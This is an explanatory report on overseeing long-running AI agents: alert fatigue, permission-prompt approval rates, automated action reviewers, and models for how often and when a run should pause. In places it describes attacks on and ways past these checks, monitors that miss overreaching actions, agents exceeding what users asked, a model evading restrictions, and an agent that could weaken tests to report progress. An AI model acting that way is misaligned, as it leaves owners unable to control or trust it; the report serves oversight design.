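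Repetition seems to matter more than time. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But they didn't become less responsive to a newly introduced reminder as the months passed. This suggests that asking an agent's owner the same question again about the same run could do more damage than using a familiar format for months.

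### Fewer alarms don't always mean safer patients

A children's bone marrow transplant unit cut its median number of cardiac monitor alarms from 180 per patient per day to 40, as Dandoy, Davies and colleagues reported in *A Team-Based Approach to Reducing Cardiac Monitor Alarms* (2014). Staff chose alarm limits for each patient, changed the electrodes daily and reviewed the settings regularly. The drop in alarms doesn't show that patients did better.

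The best-known improvement in outcomes came from adding a monitor that rarely sounded. *Impact of Pulse Oximetry Surveillance on Rescue Events and Intensive Care Unit Transfers* (Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues, 2010) describes an orthopaedic unit that began monitoring every patient's oxygen level continuously, with limits wide enough to avoid most needless alarms. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by almost half. The study compared periods before and after the change, with other units for reference, and can't separate the effect of the extra monitoring from that of the wide limits.

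Sorting drug warnings by severity has led doctors to heed more of them, though this doesn't show that patients' health improved. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same warnings, only one of which sorted them. Doctors at that hospital heeded 29% of the moderately serious warnings, compared with 10% at the other. They heeded all of the most serious ones, compared with 34%, but only because the software didn't let them continue.

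Forcing people to comply with alerts can be harmful. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested a very hard-to-override warning about a dangerous drug combination. It worked 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the usual warning, but they ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed.

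### What Claude Code users approve

The evidence on agents is newer and comes largely from one company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. The company reported 93% in March, but the two figures may come from different samples, so they don't establish a trend.

As with the drug warnings, most of these approvals were probably correct, because most commands are routine. But that doesn't explain as well why many users turned off some or all of the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about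 shell commands.

Reading a prompt may not help much anyway. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Users who can't tell from a prompt whether a command is safe have little reason to keep reading prompts.

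Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Over roughly the same period, approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

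Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, because reviewers would find fewer problems to comment on. The study did not directly measure code quality. Even at the end, reviewers approved less than half the time, far below 97%.

### One dangerous command per tester

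To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

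Testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reported overlaps give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

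Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate didn't change with the length of the session. Habituation, discounting and the difficulty of spotting rare targets could each explain the decline, and the experiment can't separate their effects. People who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts more often than people who read carefully, which would make the effect of repeated prompts look larger than it is.

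Testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts in that session. They may have been used to approving prompts in their usual work, not understood the commands, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. An owner with real invoices at stake could well approve fewer.

People caught a much higher share of bad actions in studies where those actions were common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and players caught two-thirds of them. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the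 user asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. These results fit the research on rare targets, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the game's players knew they were looking for threats.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making that product the default. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes it unlikely that excessive blocking explains the score, but that rate came from a different set of actions.

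The company's data from real work show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. An AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the check's effect. Overall, the evidence is convincing that routine approval catches little, but the size of the check's advantage is much less certain.

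### Letting software approve the actions

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions, such as shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

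Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack the agent. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But the success rate averaged 0.09% with auto mode off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models.

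Auto mode did worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about how far it was allowed to go. The March version of auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that it doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of the actions tested. It still missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review, and it blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their tasks were unlike normal use, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

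*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approval systems on 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, such as deleted data. Auto mode modestly reduced harm, from 19.7% of tasks with no approval to 14.8%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks safely (44% compared with 57%). The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the product people use.

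The lowest rate, 6.7%, came from the researchers' own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges what changed. They too were testing their own invention, but their explanation is sound. The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, and neither a person nor a model can tell which from the command alone.

None of these independent tests compared the check with human reviewers, so the claim that it outperforms people still rests mainly on Anthropic's data.

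The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve things, but notes that it still allowed 11% of the planted commands. He wanted more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. He prefers to limit what data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong approval does less damage. Later that month, an outside researcher found a way past the check and argued that agents at risk of attack belong in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. Willison agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

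Another worry is that people who no longer review actions will lose the ability to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats this as a version of the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction and support for attention rather than simply remove the person. That concern is reasonable, but a person who approves 97% of prompts isn't getting much practice at judging them either.

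In the billing migration, the check also has a limitation that better accuracy wouldn't fix. Like a permission prompt, it covers only single actions, not whether the task is still worth doing. Even after finance had decided to buy a billing service, the check would correctly approve every remaining command as safe and authorised.

### Why people push back on plans

In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging for anyone designing reflection points, because the same people, using the same software, object much more often when asked about the whole approach.

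Plans avoid several problems that make people ignore permission prompts. They come less often and differ each time, so users are less likely to get used to them. Users can usually understand a plan without working out what a shell command does. If plans often need changing, reading them is also more useful.

But the comparison doesn't prove that people think harder about plans. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a revision, which is easy before any work has started. A plan also contains many more choices that a user might dislike than a command to run the tests does. Without knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection, we can't tell whether people judged plans or commands more accurately.

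Yan's experiment suggests that asking fewer questions may not be enough. In one version, an AI model screened the 18 actions first and passed only ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, but people still blocked only 53.9% of the seven, no better than when they reviewed all 18. With only 18 actions, people had little time to tire, so the screening may have had little fatigue to relieve. Some of the unrequested actions also looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

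What the person decides may therefore matter more than how often they decide. A reflection point resembles a plan review because both concern the whole task. But if only one run in fifty should stop, that run will be a rare target too.

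## How often should a long run pause?

If only one run in fifty should stop, the owner will find nothing wrong at most pauses, and each still takes some of their time. If a run never pauses, errors can accumulate until the end. Several mathematical models compare the time spent on pauses with the harm from accumulated errors. For the billing migration, their recommendations can range from a pause every hour to no pause before the end, depending mainly on how often the agent makes serious errors and how reliably the owner notices them.

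### A square-root rule

The simplest model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it shows what matters:

1. A review costs *c* hours, which includes leaving other work, catching up on the run, deciding and getting back. With a review every *T* hours, reviews cost *c*/*T* per hour of the run.
2. Costly errors arise at random, at a rate of *r* per hour. The agent wastes all its work between an error and the next review, which always finds it.
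3. An error is equally likely at any moment between two reviews, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The agent therefore wastes *rT*/2 hours per hour of the run.

The total cost per hour is:

*c*/*T* + *rT*/2

Longer intervals shrink the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so the best interval is:

*T* = √(2*c*/*r*)

Suppose a review of the billing migration takes ten minutes and the agent makes one costly error every ten hours. The best interval is then about 1.8 hours. Reviews and wasted work together cost about 11 minutes per hour of the run, half from each. Other assumptions give quite different schedules:

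| Assumptions | Best interval | In a twelve-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute review, one costly error per ten hours | 1.8 hours | Six pauses before the end |
| The same, but an hour of the owner's time counts as five agent hours | 4.1 hours | Two pauses, after about four and eight hours |
| As in the first row, but errors are ten times rarer | 5.8 hours | One pause, about halfway |
| Both changes together | 12.9 hours | No pause before the end |

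If the agent sits idle until the owner answers, *c* also includes the wait. With the numbers in the first row, an average wait of two hours would lengthen the best interval from 1.8 to 6.6 hours.

The interval doesn't have to be exact, because doubling or halving the best length raises the time lost by only 25%. In the first row, any interval from about 55 minutes to 3 hours 40 minutes stays within that margin.

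The error rate is the hardest number to get. If an owner carefully checks 30 hours of an agent's work and finds no serious errors, they can only just rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one per ten hours. Ruling out one per hundred hours would take 300 hours without a serious error. The estimate also depends on who checks the work. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) report that two people who reviewed the same batches of job interviews conducted by an AI agent differed by 0.79 standard deviations in how they scored the agent, so a change of reviewer could easily look like a change in the agent.

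### From saving a computer's work to reviewing an agent's

The same formula appeared in 1974 as a way to decide how often a computer should save its state in case of a crash. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* proposed it to replace rules of thumb that had no real justification. The best interval is the square root of twice the time a save takes multiplied by the average time between failures, or √(2*c*/*r*), where *c* is the save time and *r* is the failure rate. At one IBM installation, a save took 15 seconds and failures came nearly 15 hours apart, so the best interval was about 21 minutes.

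The formula has held up well. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) derived it again for modern data centres in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, and also worked out the interval that maximises the share of time a system is available. For the ten-minute review, their version gives 2.0 hours instead of 1.8, if the agent can resume instantly after an error.

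But Young assumed that someone notices a failure almost immediately. A wrong guess about half-cents can go unnoticed because it doesn't crash anything. Agent errors like this are closer to the faults studied in inspection theory, which stay hidden until someone looks. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the average time such a fault goes unnoticed as half the checking interval, which is where the *T*/2 in the simple model comes from. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* balances the cost of checking against the expected loss from an undetected failure, and includes a cautious solution for when the likelihood of failure is unknown.

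How often the agent saves its state also matters when errors are hidden. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) extends Young's approach to errors that corrupt a calculation without stopping it. If the harness saves the migration only at reviews, an owner who finds an error has to send the agent back to the previous review, and the agent loses even the good work it did before the error. Each error then loses a whole interval of work instead of half of one, so the best interval falls to √(*c*/*r*), or about 1.3 hours.

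Saving more often avoids most of that loss. In one of Aupy and colleagues' examples, a save took 6 seconds and a verification took 100 seconds, and it was best to verify only at every third save. A human review takes far longer than 100 seconds, so an agent should save many times between reviews. The owner can then find the last good save by checking the middle one, then the middle of the half where the error began, and so on. With a save after each of 25 files, that takes about five checks.

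Zhang and Esposito reached the same square-root form for how often a company should re-evaluate an agent whose reliability drifts over weeks. They also proved that evaluation has no value if the company can't change anything in response. Likewise, if the owner has no real power to stop or redirect a run, reflection points only delay it, however frequent they are.

### A model based on how people check agents

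The square-root rule treats every hour of a run alike. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, model a run as a series of steps, each with its own chance of going wrong. They began by watching eight people supervise real agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check. In 33 of 40 trials, people went as far as correcting the agent, typically in four stages:

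1. Confirmation: the person compares the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if something is wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning until they find the first error.
3. Correction: they tell the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeats its work from that step onwards.

In the model, diagnosis starts from the last step the person has verified, so an earlier check shortens the search as well as the redo. Let *E*(*i*, *j*) be the expected time still needed if the person has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *B*(*i*) be the lowest value of *E*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks. Then:

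*E*(*i*, *j*) = time to confirm + P(no error) × *B*(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error at *m*) × [time to diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct *m* + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + *B*(*m* − 1)]

If the check finds no error, the person plans the next check from step *j*. If the first error was at step *m*, only the steps before *m* count as verified, so the person plans the next check from step *m* − 1.

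A check always follows the final step, so the calculation starts there and works backwards. It uses a dynamic program, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The program finds the best place for the next check from the second-to-last step, then uses that answer for the step before, and so on to the first step.

Zhou and colleagues' example has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. If nothing goes wrong, the best schedule checks the two riskiest steps together after step 2 and the other three after step 5. If the first check finds that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3. Solving the equation for this example gives an average of 7.5 units of checking and repair with the best schedule, compared with 9.0 for checking every step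 and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These figures leave out correction time, because the person has to correct every error under any schedule.

### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's schedule, an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, and 81% of participants preferred it.

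The schedule saved more time when the error came earlier. It cut task time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle. Tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent had little to redo anyway.

The 13.54% is probably too high for ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. Participants also did one error-free task, so that they wouldn't always expect an error, but it had no matching task under the other schedule. Extra checks only add time when an agent makes no mistakes. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors.

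The test with people also compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, so we can't tell from it whether careful placement beats pausing at regular intervals. In computer simulations, the model's schedule did slightly better than the best of several schedules with randomly placed checks, which suggests that most of the gain comes from having roughly the right number of checks.

Participants had nothing else to do during these tasks, which lasted about four minutes. The owner of the billing code would also have to stop working on the budget for each check and then get back into it.

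The assumed error rates are out of date as well. The simulated agent got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, rates the researchers derived from their own earlier runs of real agents. Over ten steps, those rates are consistent with the benchmarks they cite, where agents completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. Today's agents are much more reliable, which affects how often a run should pause. In the paper's own analysis of a 16-step image-editing task with 99% success per step, the best schedule is a single check at the end.

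A reliable agent can still need checks along the way in a run longer than 16 steps. With the same timings and 99% success rate, the square-root argument suggests a check roughly every dozen steps in a run of several hundred. Those timings assume that a confirmation takes only ten seconds, and a ten-minute review would justify much longer gaps between checks.

### Changing the interval during a run

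An owner rarely knows at the start whether a run will go well, but the best interval between pauses depends on that. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) tested this with an AI monitor in place of a person. While a coding agent worked on 300 bug reports from public software projects, a second model inspected its work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice.

Frequent checks helped mainly with bugs the agent had failed to fix alone. It fixed 24% of these 155 bugs when the monitor checked every 3 steps, but only 14% when the monitor checked every 15. Of the 145 bugs it had fixed alone, the agent still fixed at least 88% at every interval, and checking less often cut the computation used by about a third.

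Wang and colleagues sorted the bugs by whether the agent fixed them in a single run without a monitor. The agent might have fixed some of the bugs it missed on a second try, even without a monitor, so we can't credit the monitor with the whole 14%. That kind of luck doesn't easily explain the difference between the two intervals.

Their solution adjusts the interval based on what each inspection finds. The interval starts short and grows by a fixed amount after each inspection that finds nothing serious, up to a maximum. A serious problem resets it to the starting length. With this system, the agent fixed 76 more of the 300 bugs than it did alone, and a second agent's total rose by 47. The system also discards bad steps before they run, so timing accounts for only part of the gain.

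For the billing migration, the first pause could come after one hour, with each later gap an hour longer than the last. If all went well, the agent would pause after one, three, six and ten hours, instead of six times at regular intervals. The early pauses would also come when an uncorrected error does the most harm, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But the monitor could inspect a run every three steps without having other work interrupted, as a person would, so these results don't show how short the intervals should be for a person.

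### A reviewer who misses things

A pause that finds no problem may only mean that the owner missed one. Suppose each review has a probability *q* of finding an error that is there. It then takes 1/*q* reviews on average to find it. The first comes after *T*/2 hours on average and each further one after another *T* hours, so the agent works on with the error for *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) hours. The cost per hour becomes:

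*c*/*T* + *rT*(1/*q* − 1/2)

The best interval is now √(*c*/(*r*(1/*q* − 1/2))). If the owner finds only half the errors at each review, this interval falls from 1.8 hours to about 1.05. Even at the shorter interval, reviews and wasted work together take 19 minutes per hour, up from 11.

This assumes that a second look is as likely to catch a mistake as the first. That is reasonable if the owner was in a hurry the first time. But if they approved the wrong rounding rule because they don't know how the tax office treats half-cents, they will probably approve it at every later review.

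The owner can also catch more errors by spending longer on each review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If an error takes *k* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*). This formula can be combined with the model above. For example, suppose the owner needs five minutes to switch tasks and catch up before checking, and an error takes another five minutes to find on average.

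| Minutes of checking per review | Chance of finding an error | Best interval | Total cost per hour of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 41 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| 5 | 63% | 1.2 hours | 16.1 minutes |
| 9 | 83% | 1.8 hours | 15.3 minutes |
| 20 | 98% | 2.8 hours | 17.6 minutes |

Very short reviews do badly even at their best interval, because the owner spends time switching to the task for each review and then barely checks the work. Someone who has spent five minutes catching up should usually spend at least as long checking.

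Lijo also considers the effect of misjudging how reliable an AI system is. In an example with the same five-minute search, an error that slips through takes ten hours to fix. Someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Someone who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes.

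Under the square-root rule, misjudging the error rate tenfold in either direction raises overhead by 74%, because the rule assumes the next review always finds the error. In Lijo's model, errors can escape review for good, so trusting the agent too much is worse than trusting it too little. That model seems closer to work on a billing system, where a missed rounding error may end up on customers' invoices. Lijo's experiment used an AI reviewer rather than people. When told that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

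Unreliable reviews aren't always a reason to review more often, however. In *A quickest detection problem with false negatives*, De Angelis, Garg and Zhou (2022) studied an inspector who pays for each inspection but can watch a noisy signal for free in between. For an agent, that signal might be the number of failing tests. They proved that the less reliable the inspection is, the more strongly the inspector should suspect a fault before inspecting.

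But an unreliable inspection that finds nothing is also less reassuring. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that something is wrong, and an inspection finds nothing. If inspections miss one fault in ten, the chance falls to 9%. If they miss half, it falls only to 33%, so the owner may soon have reason to look again. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for scheduling inspections that allows for the time each one takes and for any pattern of failures.

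### When more reviews catch fewer errors

All these calculations treat the reviewer's reliability as fixed, but in Anthropic's test with professional testers, people caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after many prompts. If detection falls as reviews become more frequent, the right response to a poor reviewer can be fewer reviews instead of the extra ones these calculations recommend.

If doubling the number of reviews cuts each one's chance of finding an error by half or more, the agent keeps working with the error for longer than before, even though the owner is asked twice as often. Suppose the owner finds 80% of errors when asked every four hours but only 20% when asked every hour, because the hourly question has become routine. Even if the owner spends only one minute on each hourly review and ten on each four-hourly one, the hourly schedule would lose about 28 minutes per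 hour of the run, compared with about 21 for the four-hour schedule.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* applies this idea to single actions in a simulation. It uses 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deleting a folder or deploying new code, which the author labelled as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. An automated check scores each action's risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated person. That person catches every dangerous action they review until they reach their capacity, a set number of reviews. After that, their reliability drops by two percentage points with each review, until they catch only one dangerous action in five.

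| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the person did worse than sending only some of them, at every capacity. The automated check let some dangerous actions through, but the person was less tired when the others arrived.

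The paper assumes the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. With a flatter curve, sending everything to a human could be the safest choice. The set of actions is also unusual in that two-thirds of them are labeled dangerous, because the paper deliberately uses hard cases and counts every action that needed approval as dangerous. The simulation is good evidence that extra oversight can backfire under plausible conditions, but its percentages aren't a guide for configuring a real system.

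The simulated person also reviews one action after another and never recovers. The six pauses in a twelve-hour migration wouldn't use up even the lowest capacity in the table, and the owner would have well over an hour between them. Someone supervising three such runs would face 18 pauses, which is between the lowest and middle capacities. Fatigue of this kind is therefore a much stronger argument against hundreds of permission prompts than against a few reflection points. A handful of pauses could still become routine if the agent always asks the same question, but none of these models includes the wording of the question.

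### A goal that is no longer worth pursuing

None of the models includes the loss from continuing towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. They count errors, defined as departures from a fixed goal. Young assumed that the job should finish. Zhou and colleagues assume a clear difference between correct and incorrect results, and Wang and colleagues' monitor checks the agent's work against the original bug report.

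If finance decides at one o'clock to buy a billing service, the agent can keep converting files without error until evening. With no errors, *r* is zero and the square-root rule gives an infinite interval, so the agent would never pause.

Suppose changed goals make one twelve-hour run in twenty pointless partway through, and the owner notices at the next review. This happens about 0.004 times an hour, a rate that can be added to *r* as the missing term. With one serious error every ten hours, the best interval shortens by about two minutes. With one every hundred hours, it falls from 5.8 to 4.9 hours. If the agent makes no errors, the owner should still pause the run about every nine hours. As agents become more reliable, changed goals could become the main reason to pause.

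The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and an owner would find it even harder to estimate than the error rate, because checking the agent's work gives no information about what finance will decide. The timing of the decision to buy a billing service also doesn't depend on the agent's progress. With a pause every 1.8 hours from eight in the morning, the agent would stop at about 1:30, half an hour after the decision. With one pause halfway through the run, it would stop at two. If the only review is at the end, the agent would work for seven more hours on a migration that nobody needs.

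## What should trigger a pause?

A scheduled pause can catch a change like the finance department's decision because it happens even when nothing seems wrong. For the same reason, it often happens when there is nothing to decide. Other triggers respond to events in the run, such as rising costs, a risky command or the agent's uncertainty.

| Trigger | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
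|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The harness stops the agent after, say, four hours | Whatever the owner notices then, including a changed goal | Trouble that starts just after a pause, until the next one |
| Money or computation | The harness stops the agent when the bill reaches $100 | Runaway spending, such as endless retries | Cheap mistakes, such as a wrong rounding rule |
| Milestone | The agent stops when a defined part of the work is complete | Errors that show up in finished work | An agent that gets stuck before the milestone |
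| Hard-to-undo action | The harness stops the agent before any action on a list | Damage that nobody could repair | Slow waste, and harmful actions missing from the list |
| Departure from the forecast | The harness compares progress, cost and scope with what the owner expected | A run that is slower, dearer or wider than planned | Mistakes in work that looks on schedule |
| Monitor's warning | A second model reads the record and stops the agent if it sees trouble | Patterns that no single step reveals | Trouble the monitor can't recognise, and facts outside the record |
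| Agent's own doubt | The agent stops and asks | Gaps that appear only while doing the work | Mistakes the agent is confident about |

### Time, money and milestones

It makes sense to limit both time and money, since an agent can use a lot of one and little of the other, and the harness can easily count both. An agent that starts ten helper agents can spend a day's budget in an hour, while one that waits for slow tests takes hours and spends hardly any money.

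If the agent decides when it has reached a milestone, it could report 25 converted files after weakening the tests that some of them had failed. The harness can prevent this by running the original tests itself. A milestone also needs a time limit, because an agent stuck on the nineteenth file will never reach the twenty-fifth.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises placing checkpoints where past failures show that a person can still change the outcome. For example, if new billing code goes live at six o'clock, a checkpoint at seven is too late for the owner to do more than document the result.

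### Actions that are hard to undo

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds actions that affect anyone other than the person who delegated the task. Changing the table of invoices could meet both papers' criteria, because customers would receive any wrong bills.

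Irreversible actions seem to be rare. For a February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents, and Claude labeled only 0.8% of them as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, an agent that paused before every irreversible action would pause about eight times in a run of 1,000 actions. A coding agent might pause less often, since it can usually restore a file from a saved copy.

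It is hard to know which actions someone can undo. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public evidence on how well 50 agent systems recover from mistakes and crashes. Of 128 reports from real use, only 19 described a full recovery. Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, fully worked in one of 15 reports. People are probably more likely to post about a failed recovery than a smooth one, so the true rates should be higher. Even so, a company should test its undo function before letting an agent treat an action as reversible.

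This kind of pause is usually a permission prompt, and the owner may approve the command without thinking about the migration. But the moment before the invoices table changes may also be the last chance to stop with little to undo, so it is a good time to ask about the whole run.

### Departures from the forecast

A forecast can reveal trouble well before a budget runs out. Suppose the owner expects the agent to convert sixty files in twelve hours for $300, which is five files an hour at $5 each. After three hours the agent has spent $75, as planned, but has converted only six files instead of fifteen. At that rate of $12.50 per file, the whole job would cost $750. A rule about the cost per file could stop the agent now, three hours before a $150 spending limit would.

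The harness can monitor the scope of the work in a similar way. In their review of agent harnesses, Zhou and colleagues describe hooks, pieces of code that run automatically at certain events, such as a tool call or a file change. A hook could pause the migration when the agent edits a file outside the original sixty or edits a test.

Early forecasts are often wrong, however. The first few files may be slow because the agent is still learning how the code fits together, and a strict rule would stop it for being slow. The owner could wait for ten files before applying the rule, or allow some margin. The closest evidence for such rules is the product-launch experiment, in which managers were less likely to continue a failing launch when they had committed to a stopping rule.

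### A monitor that reads the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's work from step to step. The company built it after a model designed for very long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use and the company paused access. Automated checks of single actions can miss a harmful sequence in which each step looks acceptable.

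The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has continued adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company doesn't report rates for catches or false alarms, and without a false-alarm rate it is hard to judge whether users would keep taking the warnings seriously.

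OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training the model specifically to remember them kept it aligned for longer. For the billing migration, this is a reason to put limits in the harness as well as in the instructions. An agent told at eight in the morning to stop at $150 might not do so by evening, but a few lines of code in the harness would still enforce the limit.

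A monitor that looks for broken rules would miss an agent that obeys every instruction while converting files nobody needs. The monitor could also check for lack of progress, but it still couldn't take the finance department's decision into account unless someone added that to the record.

The owner can notice some problems without the agent pausing. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested Sidecar, an assistant that reads an agent's run and points out decisions the agent made but didn't mention. It helped the 16 participants notice where their instructions had been vague. But Sidecar is for people waiting a few minutes for an agent, and an owner in a budget meeting wouldn't see its messages.

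### When agents stop by themselves

In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more on harder tasks, but Claude Code's requests for clarification increased faster.

An agent's willingness to stop matters most when nobody is watching closely. In the data on other companies' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement.

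The agent stopped mostly over questions about how to proceed, while people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The agent could presumably have asked for some of the facts they supplied.

Experienced users approved fewer actions themselves but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to recognise trouble. They may also have been giving the agent harder work, which would need more correction.

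The study counts questions but doesn't show whether they were worth asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as plan review may affect how often it stops. The data on stops come from interactive sessions with one company's product, so the results may not apply to an agent running unattended.

### Do agents know when to ask?

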